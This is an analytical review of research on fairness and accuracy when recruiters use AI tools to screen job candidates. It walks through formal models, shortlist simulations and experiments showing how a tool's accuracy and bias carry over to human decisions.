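The same formula shows how a fair tool can lead to unequal decisions. To get the true positive rate (TPR), count only suitable candidates and let *a* be the share of them that the tool recommends. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of suitable men and 80% of suitable women, so its TPR gap is zero. The recruiter invites 95% of the suitable men it recommends but 85% of the suitable women it recommends, and invites 40% of the suitable men it missed but 20% of the suitable women it missed. The assisted TPR is then 84% for men and 72% for women, a gap of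 −12 points that testing the tool alone could not have revealed.

### When ignoring sex widens the gap

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021), by Talia Gillis, Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, shows with a formal model that keeping information about sex out of a tool can backfire when the person using it has false beliefs about men and women.

In a simple case of the model, a manager estimates how well each candidate would perform, and the estimate is the decision. The disparity is the average estimate for men minus the average estimate for women. Let *d* be the true difference in average performance and *b* the difference the manager expects before using the tool. The tool learns from *n* past workers, half men and half women. Individual performance varies around each group's average with variance σ², and the manager's uncertainty about each group's average has variance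 τ².

For every candidate, a group-blind tool gives the average performance of all past workers, while a group-aware tool gives the average for past workers of the candidate's own sex. If each tool decides alone, the group-blind tool has a disparity of 0 and the group-aware tool has an average disparity of *d*.

Now let each tool assist the manager, who knows each candidate's sex and how the tool works. The group-blind average may show that workers in general perform better or worse than the manager thought. The manager then moves both estimates by the same amount, *s*:

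(men's estimate + *s*) − (women's estimate + *s*) = *b*

The manager has learned nothing about the difference between men and women, so the disparity is still *b*.

With the group-aware tool, the manager gets evidence about each group separately. Each average comes from *n*/2 workers, so its variance is 2σ²/*n*. By Bayes' rule, the manager gives the tool's figure a weight of

*k* = τ² / (τ² + 2σ²/*n*)

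and gives the original belief the remaining 1 − *k*. The disparity is then *k*·*d* + (1 − *k*)·*b*.

Suppose men truly average 1 point more than women on a performance scale, but the manager believes the difference is 4. Let σ² = 100, τ² = 25 and *n* = 100. Then 2σ²/*n* = 2, *k* = 25/27 ≈ 0.93, and the assisted disparity is 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 4 ≈ 1.22.

The table also gives the mean squared error of the estimates of the two group averages, assuming the manager is right about the average for all workers.

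| Tool | Disparity alone | Disparity when assisting | Error alone | Error when assisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 0 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.11 |
| Group-aware | 1 | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.73 |

The group-blind tool does better on both measures when it decides alone, but worse on both when it assists the manager. It is more accurate alone because it learns from 100 people instead of 50, which more than makes up for ignoring a small true difference. When it assists the manager, it leaves the false belief uncorrected, and the resulting errors outweigh that advantage.

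Gillis and colleagues prove that such a reversal can occur. In this simple case, it occurs whenever the true difference is above zero and the manager overestimates it (0 < *d* < *b*). A manager who believes there is no difference would produce less disparity with the group-blind tool, so the right choice of tool depends on what its users believe.

The assumptions are demanding, and I would single out (as the most fragile) the idea that managers understand what the score includes.

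A manager who doesn't realise that the group-aware score already reflects sex might apply the believed 4-point difference on top of it. The disparity would then be 5, worse than with the group-blind tool. Evidence also can't help if the manager marks women down out of preference. In the abstract of a talk on the same work, Gillis (2025) describes a version of the model that covers preferences as well as beliefs. The "true" difference is also only as accurate as the performance records behind it. If past supervisors underrated women, the manager would pick up that bias from a group-aware tool.

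Anti-discrimination law may also bar an employer from using a protected trait such as sex in its scores. The employer could instead try to use training to correct the false belief, and then test whether managers' estimates change.

### The online experiment

The researchers also tested the idea in an experiment. Their preregistered plan (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes the task and sets a target of 1,250 participants. American adults recruited online saw up to 12 profiles of people who had taken a six-question maths test, and guessed each person's score. Each profile gave the person's gender and age, and whether they had a degree. More accurate guesses earned more money.

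The "tool" was an average score from earlier test-takers. Some participants saw the average for everyone, some for people in the same age range, and some for people of the same age range and education. Within each group, half saw an average that combined men and women, and half saw one for the test-taker's own gender. The researchers also made two sets of profiles that were identical except for swapped genders, so other differences between the people in the profiles could not explain a gender gap in the guesses.

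Gender-specific averages reduced the average gap between guesses about men and guesses about women, as the researchers had predicted. They call the results preliminary. The task also differs from hiring, because the participants were not recruiters, had no colleagues to answer to, and were estimating scores on a test that someone had already marked.

The result doesn't show that people reason as the model assumes. In the model, the manager learns that the difference between the groups is smaller than expected. Participants could also have produced a smaller gap by staying close to whatever number was on the screen, without changing their beliefs. The explanation matters to an employer because a manager whose beliefs have changed should judge candidates more fairly in an interview, where there is no score to follow, but one who was just following the number would not.

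Such an experiment needs a fairly large sample. Gillis and colleagues calculated from pilot data that they needed 750 people in the main comparison for a 90% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, and few employers have that many recruiters.

### Even shortlists and uneven hires

So far, the manager has judged every candidate. In most hiring, the tool first selects which candidates the manager sees, and that selection can undo an effort at fairness even if the manager is unbiased.

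American law bars hiring quotas, so many employers instead aim for equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Suppose 70 men and 30 women apply for ten jobs, and the two groups are equally good on average. The tool shortlists the ten highest-scoring men and the ten highest-scoring women. If the manager ranks candidates exactly as the tool does, the manager will hire the ten with the highest scores overall, typically seven men and three women. The manager would have hired the same ten without a balanced shortlist. If the manager's judgements are unrelated to the tool's scores, about five men and five women will get the jobs.

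Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, proved the general result that the more closely the tool's scores correlate with the manager's, the less an even shortlist increases the diversity of hires. They then estimated the size of the effect from the records of eight American technology companies, with about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs. They trained one model to predict who passed screening and another to predict whom managers approved at the first interview. The average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43.

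They used these estimates to simulate hiring for jobs where most applicants were men, the shortlist had equal numbers of men and women, and the manager treated both alike.

| Jobs | Women among applicants | Women on the shortlist | Women among finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and technical | 23% | 50% | 36% |
| Legal and public relations | 35% | 50% | 44% |
| All | 31% | 50% | 41% |

The share of women fell from 50% to 41% without any bias from the managers, though an employer who saw the drop might well accuse them of it. The women on the shortlist had lower average scores only because the tool had fewer women to choose from and had to go further down the list to find enough of them.

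The 41% is an estimate, since no company in the data ran this experiment. Both models used résumés and job descriptions, so they don't account for what managers learned in interviews, and the real correlation may be lower. A lower correlation would make gender-balanced shortlists more effective than the table suggests. The simulation also assumes that managers don't react to the policy, but some might take a woman less seriously if they thought she was on the shortlist to balance the numbers.

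Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a tool that picks equal numbers of men and women whom the manager is likely to rate about equally. In their simulations, this led to the largest share of women among hires, with little loss of quality. They also find that when a tool and a manager are similarly accurate, hires are better on average the less the two agree, because a second opinion that repeats the first adds little information. This is a problem for any vendor that advertises how closely its scores match those of a client's managers.

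Equal TPRs at each stage don't guarantee an equal process either. Suppose a tool is tested alone on 100 suitable men and 100 suitable women and passes 50 of each. The manager, tested alone on all 200, would also approve 50 of each. But the two agree more often about men, so the manager would approve 40 of the men the tool passes and only 20 of the women. The whole process then has a TPR of 40% for men and 20% for women, although the tool and the manager each have a TPR of 50% for both groups. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, prove that fair stages may not produce a fair process under a definition of this kind, and identify some conditions in which they do.

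Managers also compare candidates with one another, so two equally good applicants can have very different chances if one is on a shortlist with three outstanding candidates and the other is on a shortlist with none. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) study processes in which people drop out and later decisions depend on who is left. They prove that the unfairness can be arbitrarily large with just two stages, and that simple audits cannot uncover it. Their remedy requires the designer of the early stage to take some account of the later one, which a vendor can hardly do without knowing how its clients choose.

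### What an evaluator can work out in advance

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that essentially no rule for combining a recruiter's judgement with a tool's is safe with every tool and every recruiter. Any fixed rule that doesn't always defer to the same party will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. This is true even when both are calibrated, meaning that of the candidates to whom one of them gives an 80% chance of being suitable, 80% are.

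Two invented pools of ten candidates show why a tool's own score does not determine the result. The recruiter's estimates are the same in both pools, and so are the tool's. Both the recruiter and the tool are calibrated in each pool.

| Candidates | Recruiter's estimate | Tool's estimate | Suitable in pool A | Suitable in pool B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 0 | 1 |
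| 1 | 40% | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 40% | 40% | 2 | 1 |

If the recruiter or the tool decides alone and invites everyone above 50%, 7 of the 10 decisions are right in either pool. If the employer averages their estimates, both disputed candidates get 60% and an invitation, so 6 decisions are right in pool A and 8 in pool B. If it invites only candidates with both estimates above 50%, 8 are right in pool A and 6 in pool B. The employer cannot tell from the estimates which pool it has. To find out, it must record both estimates for the same candidates and learn which of them were suitable.

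The theorem allows one exception, which is that it is safe to defer to a party who is completely and justifiably certain, not just very confident. A recruiter could therefore follow the tool except where it has made an undeniable mistake, such as overlooking a licence that the applicant plainly holds.

Theory becomes more useful with some data on users. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true, with the help of an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They first measured how often people were right at each level of the AI's estimate. They used those figures to predict the accuracy of five arrangements, which differed in what people saw and whether the AI handled some cases alone. When they tested all five, every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the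 actual accuracy.

Some of their findings would be worth checking in hiring. When the AI was confident, people would have been right more often if they had followed it. They gave the AI's judgement about the right weight but gave their own too much. A display with only three levels, much like the red, amber and green labels on some hiring dashboards, worked about as well as showing the exact probability.

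Agarwal and colleagues also used their measurements to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in the experiment. The best arrangement still gave people some of the cases, but it was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The estimate required no new participants. It assumes that people respond to a given probability the same way whichever model produced it, but recruiters who learn over several months that a tool is nearly always right may stop checking.

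An employer could use the same method to compare several designs after testing only one. But an employer has no list of candidates known to be suitable or unsuitable, whereas fact-checkers have databases of statements known to be true or false. The employer would also have to measure responses separately for men, women and any other groups it wanted to compare, because a single average would hide the differences in *c* and *w* that make the results unfair even when the tool is fair.

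## An experiment comparing people, models and people with models

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Andi Peng, Besmira Nushi and colleagues, 2022) compared people, models, and people with models at guessing someone's occupation from a biography. This task can stand in for hiring in an experiment because occupation, unlike suitability, has a known right answer. The researchers wanted to know whether a model's accuracy and gender bias carry over to the people it advises, and concluded that developers need to test this before deployment.

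### Choosing four biographies out of eight

The researchers collected 397,907 professional biographies from the web. They removed the first sentence of each, which named the person's occupation, and masked names as well as they could. They left in words such as "she" and "he", so readers could usually tell whether the person was a woman or a man.

Participants saw a slate of eight biographies and picked the four that belonged to a given occupation. A surgeon slate, for example, held four surgeons and four physicians, with two women and two men in each occupation. Because of this balance, a perfect reader would pick two women and two men, so any consistent gap between the numbers of women and men picked must come from the reader or the tool. The same group had studied balanced slates before, in *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019).

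The six occupations formed three pairs that the models often confused: attorney and paralegal, surgeon and physician, professor and teacher. Each occupation had 200 slates, for a total of 1,200 slates and 9,600 biographies to judge. Because everyone had to pick exactly four biographies per slate, each wrong pick left out a right one. The TPR therefore equals the share of all eight judgements that are right, and guessing gives 50%.

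Three recommenders judged the same slates:

- The random recommender picked four biographies by coin flip.
- The bag-of-words model ignored word order, gave each word a weight for each occupation, and added up the weights.
- The neural network, a small one with a single layer, could respond to words in combination, which makes its choices harder to trace.

Participants with a tool saw one extra column on the screen. It showed the occupation's name beside the four recommended biographies and "Not Selected" beside the other four, with no confidence score or explanation. The instructions called the output "just a recommendation" that people were free to disregard. The column looked the same for every tool, so any difference between the tools' effects must come from which biographies they recommended.

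The participants were Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They took part in August and September 2019 and earned $15 an hour. Each person could join only one of four groups. One group worked unaided, and the other three each had a different recommender. Each group judged 9,600 biographies, for a total of 38,400 judgements.

### The better tool gave the worse team

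The table gives the TPR for each occupation. The random recommender alone scored between 49% and 51%.

| Occupation | People alone | People with random advice | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Bag-of-words alone | People with bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 60% | 57% | 79% | 66% | 78% | 70% |
| Paralegal | 60% | 56% | 87% | 68% | 78% | 70% |
| Physician | 52% | 52% | 85% | 61% | 85% | 66% |
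| Surgeon | 61% | 61% | 89% | 68% | 82% | 74% |
| Professor | 59% | 59% | 85% | 70% | 87% | 75% |
| Teacher | 53% | 54% | 86% | 61% | 87% | 74% |

People alone did little better than guessing. Both trained models improved people's choices in all six occupations, and every improvement was statistically significant. But no hybrid team came close to complementarity. Participants would have scored 8 to 25 points higher if they had simply copied the tool.

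Random advice did not significantly reduce people's accuracy. This is limited reassurance, because they were only slightly more accurate than chance and so had little to lose by following it.

The neural network did better than bag-of-words for attorneys, paralegals and surgeons when the models were tested alone. When people used the models, bag-of-words did better in all six occupations. For surgeons, an employer that tested only the models would have picked the neural network, which was 7 points better, and ended up with decisions 6 points worse than with bag-of-words.

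### Where the neural network's advantage went

The accuracy identity (assisted accuracy = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*w*) shows what happened with surgeons. Peng and colleagues measured "conformity", the share of assisted decisions that match the tool's. People's decisions matched the tool's in 64.5% of the cases the neural network got wrong and 80.9% of the cases bag-of-words got wrong. Each biography has only two possible answers, so people were right in the remaining cases, which makes *w* 0.355 for the neural network and 0.191 for bag-of-words.

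The paper does not give *c*, the chance that people ended up right when the tool was right, but the other numbers determine it:

neural network: 0.68 = 0.89 × *c* + 0.11 × 0.355, so *c* ≈ 0.72

bag-of-words: 0.74 = 0.82 × *c* + 0.18 × 0.191, so *c* ≈ 0.86

These two values are this report's own calculation, not a result from Peng and colleagues, and rounding in the published figures could move each by about a point. Per 100 judgements about surgeons, they give:

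| | Neural network | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 89 | 82 |
| Tool right, and people right | 64 | 71 |
| Tool wrong | 11 | 18 |
| Tool wrong, but people right | 4 | 3 |
| People right in total | 68 | 74 |

In every 100 judgements with each model, participants rejected 25 correct recommendations from the neural network and 11 from bag-of-words. That difference of 14 outweighed the network's 7-point lead in accuracy. The paper emphasises that participants were also more likely to accept errors from bag-of-words, but this added only about 3 wrong judgements in 100. Participants corrected 3 of the 18 bag-of-words errors, and would have corrected about 6 if they had accepted them at the same rate as the neural network's errors.

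Conformity overstates reliance because it includes answers people would have given anyway, but the published figures can be used to correct for this. On surgeon slates, people working alone agreed with the neural network on 59.9% of judgements, with bag-of-words on 57.5%, and with the coin on 48.5%. When people saw the recommendations, agreement rose to about 71%, 85% and 67%, calculated with the same identity. So people followed bag-of-words on about 65% of the judgements where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, the coin on about 36%, and the neural network on about 28%.

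Surprisingly, a coin swayed people more than the neural network, the most accurate tool in the study, although the difference may not be real. Nothing here suggests that participants could tell the neural network was good. They received no feedback on earlier answers, they were not told how accurate it was, and their own judgement was too weak to check its answers. An employer could tell recruiters how accurate a tool is, but that might not help them use it better.

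### The gender gaps

The next table gives the TPR gap in percentage points. A positive number means the TPR was higher for women, and an asterisk marks a gap that is significantly different from zero (p < 0.01).

| Occupation | People alone | People with random advice | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Bag-of-words alone | People with bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
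| Attorney | −2 | −2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Paralegal | +9* | +7 | +11* | +3 | +23* | +15* |
| Physician | −2 | 0 | +9* | 0 | +5 | +6 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −13* | −7* | −3 | −16* | −16* |
| Professor | +2 | 0 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| Teacher | +10* | +3 | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 |

Peng and colleagues conclude from these figures that the neural network removed people's bias. Unaided participants favoured women as paralegals and teachers, but participants with the network had no significant gender gap in any occupation. The researchers also conclude that bag-of-words passed its own bias on to its users, most clearly with surgeons, where unaided participants had no significant gap and those with the tool favoured men by 16 points.

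The paper is inconsistent on the first conclusion. According to the text, the neural network had no significant bias in any occupation, but the table marks significant gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons. The table is probably right. Each occupation had 400 women and 400 men to find, and with samples of that size, an 11-point gap in the network's choices of paralegals is more than four standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation).

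With paralegals, both the people and the network favoured women by about 10 points, but together they favoured women by only 3. An unbiased tool could dilute human bias, but this one had about the same bias as the people, so it is hard to think of a reason for the drop other than luck.

The smaller gaps with the network could be due to chance. The paper infers a difference because one gap is statistically significant and the other is not, but the difference itself needs a test. For paralegals, the gap fell from 9 points for people alone to 3 for people with the network, but the standard error of that 6-point fall is about 5 points, assuming the choices are independent. For teachers, the gap fell by 8 points, again with a standard error of about 5. Neither fall is convincing evidence that the network made people fairer.

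Comparing the two hybrid teams directly gives a firmer result. Their gaps differ by 12 points for paralegals (2.6 standard errors) and 13 points for surgeons (2.9 standard errors), and by 0 to 6 points in the other four occupations. So the choice of tool probably affected fairness in two of the six occupations, even though the screen looked identical.

People given random advice favoured male surgeons by 13 points, even though the advice was not biased towards men. That isn't reliably different from the 6 points for people alone. The simplest explanation is that participants already favoured male surgeons by perhaps 10 points, and the unaided group showed less of this bias by chance. If so, bag-of-words added less bias than the paper suggests.

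The gap also doesn't show which group gained. Each surgeon slate had two women and two men to find, so the overall TPR is the average of the women's and men's rates, and both can be calculated from the tables. Unaided participants found 58% of the women surgeons and 64% of the men. With either tool, the rate for women rose to about 66%, while the rate for men rose to about 70% with the neural network and 82% with bag-of-words. Women therefore did no worse with bag-of-words, the "biased" tool, than with the neural network, and its larger gap came from a larger gain for men. In real hiring, however, those extra men would be competing with the women for the same job.

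### Did people trust the simpler model more?

Peng and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed bag-of-words more because it is the more interpretable model. Its choices depend on individual words, so people may have formed a sense of how it worked and trusted it. They also suggest that an opaque tool may make people reflect more. The study did not measure trust or understanding.

I doubt the trust explanation, mainly because of how little participants saw.

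A bag-of-words model is interpretable to someone who can look at its weights, but these participants saw four labels on a slate of eight and had no indication that different models existed. The study also had just one model of each type, so it can't separate any effect of the architecture from the effect of which biographies each model happened to get wrong.

Following a tool is weak evidence of trust. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and point out that time pressure or low self-confidence can also affect reliance. Both seem quite likely among crowd workers who could barely do the task unaided.

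The wider evidence also doesn't show that people follow a model more because they can see how it works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people and found that participants did not follow a transparent model's predictions more when doing so would have helped. Transparency did make them worse at catching the model's large mistakes, probably because there was too much information on the screen. That is unlikely to explain the similar bag-of-words result, because Peng's participants had hardly any information on the screen.

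Other explanations are possible, and the published figures help with two of them.

One possible explanation is that people and bag-of-words make the same mistakes, but this can't be the main reason, because the tool changed people's answers. Peng and colleagues checked for shared mistakes and found that unaided people agreed with the two trained models about equally often. Their check covers all judgements, not just the errors, but the overlap in errors can be worked out too. People alone would have been right on roughly 60% of the surgeon judgements that bag-of-words got wrong. After seeing its advice, they were right on 19%.

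The other possible explanation is that people follow a tool that shares their prejudices. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) describes an experiment by Zipperling and colleagues in which participants whose own decisions were more gender-biased relied more on a "gendered" AI than on an "ungendered" one. This could have contributed to the paralegal and surgeon results, where bag-of-words had the larger gaps. It doesn't explain the teacher results, where the two models had almost the same gap (+4 and +3 points) but people accepted 80% of the bag-of-words errors and 62% of the neural network's.

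The remaining possibility, which is worth testing, is that the bag-of-words errors looked more plausible. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used AI predictions, including predictions of occupation from biographies. People overrode a prediction when they had a strong sense of the right answer, when an explanation relied on evidence they thought irrelevant, or when they suspected the AI would handle that kind of case badly. If a tool predicts "teacher" because a biography mentions students, the reader has no such reason to object, even if they would have chosen differently alone. A researcher could test this by showing people both models' errors, without saying which model made them, and asking how believable each error is.

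What an employer should do depends on why people accept a tool's errors. If they accept them because the tool is interpretable, there is a case for hiding how it works. Peng and colleagues regard an opaque model as a shortcut to reducing bias, and would rather look for direct methods, such as requiring people to justify their decisions. If people accept errors because they look plausible, hiding how the tool works won't help much, and an employer would do better to look at the tool's typical mistakes and show recruiters examples.

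### How far the result carries to recruiting

The participants were not recruiters and had nothing at stake in the choice. Professional recruiters may know more about the occupations they hire for, which would raise *w* if it helped them catch more errors. But they could also be more confident in their own judgement and override more good advice, which would lower *c*. The surgeon figures show that this second effect can do a lot of harm.

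The task also differs from hiring. A recruiter rarely has to work out whether an applicant is a surgeon, because it is on the CV. The recruiter's harder task is to judge which surgeon would be better at the job, but the four wrong answers on each slate were physicians, not weaker surgeons. Gender stereotypes may also work differently. Someone who guesses that a woman in a law firm is a paralegal is using a crude statistical cue about occupations, whereas a hiring manager's bias often concerns competence or commitment. The gaps in this experiment therefore can't be used as estimates of gaps in hiring, which could be larger or smaller.

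The models are very old by the standards of late 2026. Current tools use much more capable language models, so overriding good advice would probably account for even more of the loss. Current tools also give written reasons, which could increase reliance on both good and bad advice. The 2019 data can't show by how much, because participants saw no reasons.

The paper reports 1,600 tasks for unaided people and 4,800 for people with tools. At eight biographies per task, that would make 51,200 judgements, not 38,400. The lower number fits the 1,200 slates exactly if 4,800 was the total for all four groups, and the standard errors above are based on that assumption.

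The accuracy result holds despite these weaknesses. People did better with bag-of-words in all six occupations, by 2 to 13 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. This shows that a tool-only test can rank two tools in the wrong order, at least with users like these. The claims about bias are much less well supported.

### What later researchers did with it

Microsoft has released the judgements as a dataset called *Hybrid Hiring* (2024), and the download page lists version 1.0, dated July 2024. No published study seems to have reused it, although the individual judgements would allow proper tests of the differences between groups.

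Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl used the same kind of task. They had 600 people decide, with advice from an AI, whether biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Each person judged 14 biographies one at a time, so choosing one candidate did not mean leaving out another. The researchers selected the biographies so that the AI was wrong on six of them, all in line with gender stereotypes. This gave them far more errors to study than a natural sample would, but it makes their participants' accuracy weak evidence of how a tool would perform in ordinary use. No group worked without advice, so the study is not a three-way comparison.

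Their recommendations were identical in every condition, and only the words highlighted as reasons changed. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words were gendered than when they were job-relevant, according to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from De-Arteaga's university. In Peng's experiment, which showed no reasons, people's acceptance of wrong advice differed by 8 to 20 points between the two trained models. The two numbers measure different things, but they suggest that which candidates a tool gets wrong can matter at least as much as how its recommendations are explained.

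Chen and colleagues compared people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. In their small study, people with the AI did better than either alone when the screen showed two similar past cases along with the AI's predictions and the correct answers. Most participants had experience with machine learning, so recruiters might not get the same benefit.

Nobody appears to have repeated the original design with professional recruiters, although Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, have since made a three-way comparison using records of real recruiting. Later summaries oversimplify the 2022 findings. Baumler and Daumé report that teams using the neural network were less gender-biased than either the people or the model alone, and that the opposite was true with bag-of-words. The second claim fits the figures poorly. With paralegals, for instance, the bag-of-words team's gap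 was 15 points, between the 9 for people alone and the 23 for the model alone.

The effect of bias would still be hard to isolate if the experiment were repeated with better models. The neural network and the bag-of-words model differed in accuracy, in their gender gaps and in which biographies they got wrong, because the researchers did not control the biases that training produced. To measure how much of a tool's bias people pass on, an experimenter has to set the bias deliberately and keep the tool's other properties constant.

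## Experiments in which the advice is deliberately biased

Experimenters who deliberately bias a tool's advice know the size of the bias, so they can measure how much of it reaches the final decisions. Two large experiments have done this for hiring, and their results seem to conflict. In an American experiment, people adopted most of whatever racial preference was built into the tool. In a European one, professionals hardly followed the tool, but their choices still shifted in the direction of its bias.

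### Three places for four qualified candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and got usable data from 528. In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and another two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, because his work history was in a different occupation. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships in student and heritage associations indicated their race.

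The researchers tried to make the four qualified candidates equally good. A language model wrote eight work histories for each job, 40 people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the most similar ratings. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

Participants first chose without advice, then did three more rounds in random order with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about three quarters of the time, the rate at which three real language models favoured them in a simulation, or favoured the other group at that same rate.

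The table gives the estimated probability that a participant favoured White candidates, meaning that two of the three people chosen were White.

| Advice | How often the tool favoured White candidates | Participants, high-status jobs | Participants, low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Neutral | 0.50 | 0.488 | 0.537 |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 0.74–0.77 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
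| Severe bias for White candidates | 1.00 | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 0.24–0.26 | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0.00 | 0.093 | 0.138 |

Suppose each participant either adopts the tool's preference or chooses as they would have without it, and let *f* be the share who adopt it. For severe bias towards White candidates in high-status jobs,

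*f* × 1 + (1 − *f*) × 0.493 = 0.904

so *f* ≈ 0.81. Severe bias in the other direction also gives 0.81. For low-status jobs, *f* is 0.74 when the bias favours White candidates and 0.67 when it disfavours them. The share *f* is a measure of pass-through, the part of a planted bias that ends up in people's decisions. With moderate bias it comes out between 0.83 and 1.06, but the 1,526 rounds in the analysis are spread over 12 combinations of advice and job status, so those figures could easily be off by 0.2 or more.

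The 90% figure is how often participants left out one of the two non-White candidates when the tool recommended the two White ones, not the share of chosen candidates who were White. Anyone who ruled out the unqualified candidate had three places for four people, so they only had to decide whom to leave out. The 90% figure therefore implies a selection rate of about 95% for White candidates and 55% for the others, an impact ratio of 0.58. The tool's own ratio was zero. Participants were less extreme than the tool largely because the rules forced them to pick someone it had not recommended.

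Following the tool also didn't lower the quality of the candidates chosen, since all four were equally good. Participants who had no reason to suspect the recommendation could reasonably use it to break the tie. They had little chance to become suspicious, because each saw severely biased advice in only one round, and the instructions presented the study as a test of whether AI recommendations resemble people's choices and save time. The experiment is strong evidence that people who show no racial preference of their own can still pass on a tool's bias, but it is a much weaker test of whether a reviewer would notice a tool favouring the same group week after week.

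Some participants were probably skimming, too. The researchers dropped 345 of the original 2,300 rounds, or 15%, because a participant chose the unqualified candidate. They dropped another 429 because of a mistake in the recommendations shown to early participants.

### People who thought the advice was poor

At the end, participants rated the quality of the advice and its importance to them. Those who rated the quality as poor still followed the advice. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates when the advice was severely biased against White candidates than when there was no advice.

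Among people who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias that matched American stereotypes, recommending White candidates for high-status jobs and the others for low-status ones, changed choices by only 4% on average. Severe bias against the stereotypes changed them by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise the familiar kind of bias more easily. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the groups who dismissed the advice were small, so the contrast may not be reliable. But an employer can't find out whether recruiters rely on a tool by asking what they think of it.

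Participants' hiring experience, knowledge of AI in hiring and stated beliefs about race and status did not help predict their choices.

### Does an implicit association test help?

An implicit association test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into paired categories. In this version the categories were racial groups and high or low status. A person who sorts faster when "White" shares a key with "high status" gets a score showing that association. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Half of the participants took the test before choosing candidates and half took it afterwards.

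According to the paper's abstract, taking the test first can raise the selection of candidates who don't fit the stereotype by 13%. In the detailed results, the order of the tasks interacted with job status (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The 13% is a trend for Black candidates in high-status jobs, and the figure for Hispanic candidates is similar. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the trend was a 12.6% fall in preference for them in low-status jobs. That counts as less stereotyped, but it is hardly fairer to Asian applicants for jobs such as usher.

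A more basic problem is that the test may not be a safeguard against a biased tool. The effect of taking it first is an average over all the rounds, including those with no advice, and Wilson and colleagues list no significant interaction between the order of the tasks and the advice. So participants may have leaned a little away from stereotypes whatever the tool recommended. If the tool already favours non-White candidates for high-status jobs, that would add to its bias. Participants' scores on the test also did not predict their choices, and they took it minutes before choosing, whereas an employee might have done the training a year ago.

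### The European Commission's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran its experiment with real applicants and real professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up sets of four small numbers for five minutes. They managed 61 sums on average. These people were the job applicants, and the number of sums was their performance. (Half of the study concerned bank loans and used a different task.)

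The researchers then trained two models to predict which applicants would be in the top 30%. Both used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" model also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, of whom 706 did the hiring version. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, either unaided or with one of the models. Most pairs differed in gender or in nationality, but not both. The screen listed six facts about each applicant, with the tool's grade for each fact and an overall grade.

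After stating which characteristics mattered to them, participants saw the tool's preferences in the same format. Those with the generic model read that it took account of gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, while those with the fair model read that relying on it would ensure they did not. The professionals in the hiring version earned more if the person they hired had done more sums.

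Participants barely followed either tool. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the fair model more than the generic one, but found no difference.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the same experiment, describes the disadvantage of ignoring the advice. The table shows the average number of sums in the hiring version.

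| | No tool | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom participants chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Applicants whom the tool recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

With or without a tool, the professionals did no better than they would have by choosing at random. Gaudeul and colleagues describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion. That seems right for the generic model, since following it every time would have earned about €0.84 more. The term fits less well for the fair model, whose recommended applicants did only 1.3 more sums than the ones people chose, worth about €0.22 at the experiment's rate of pay.

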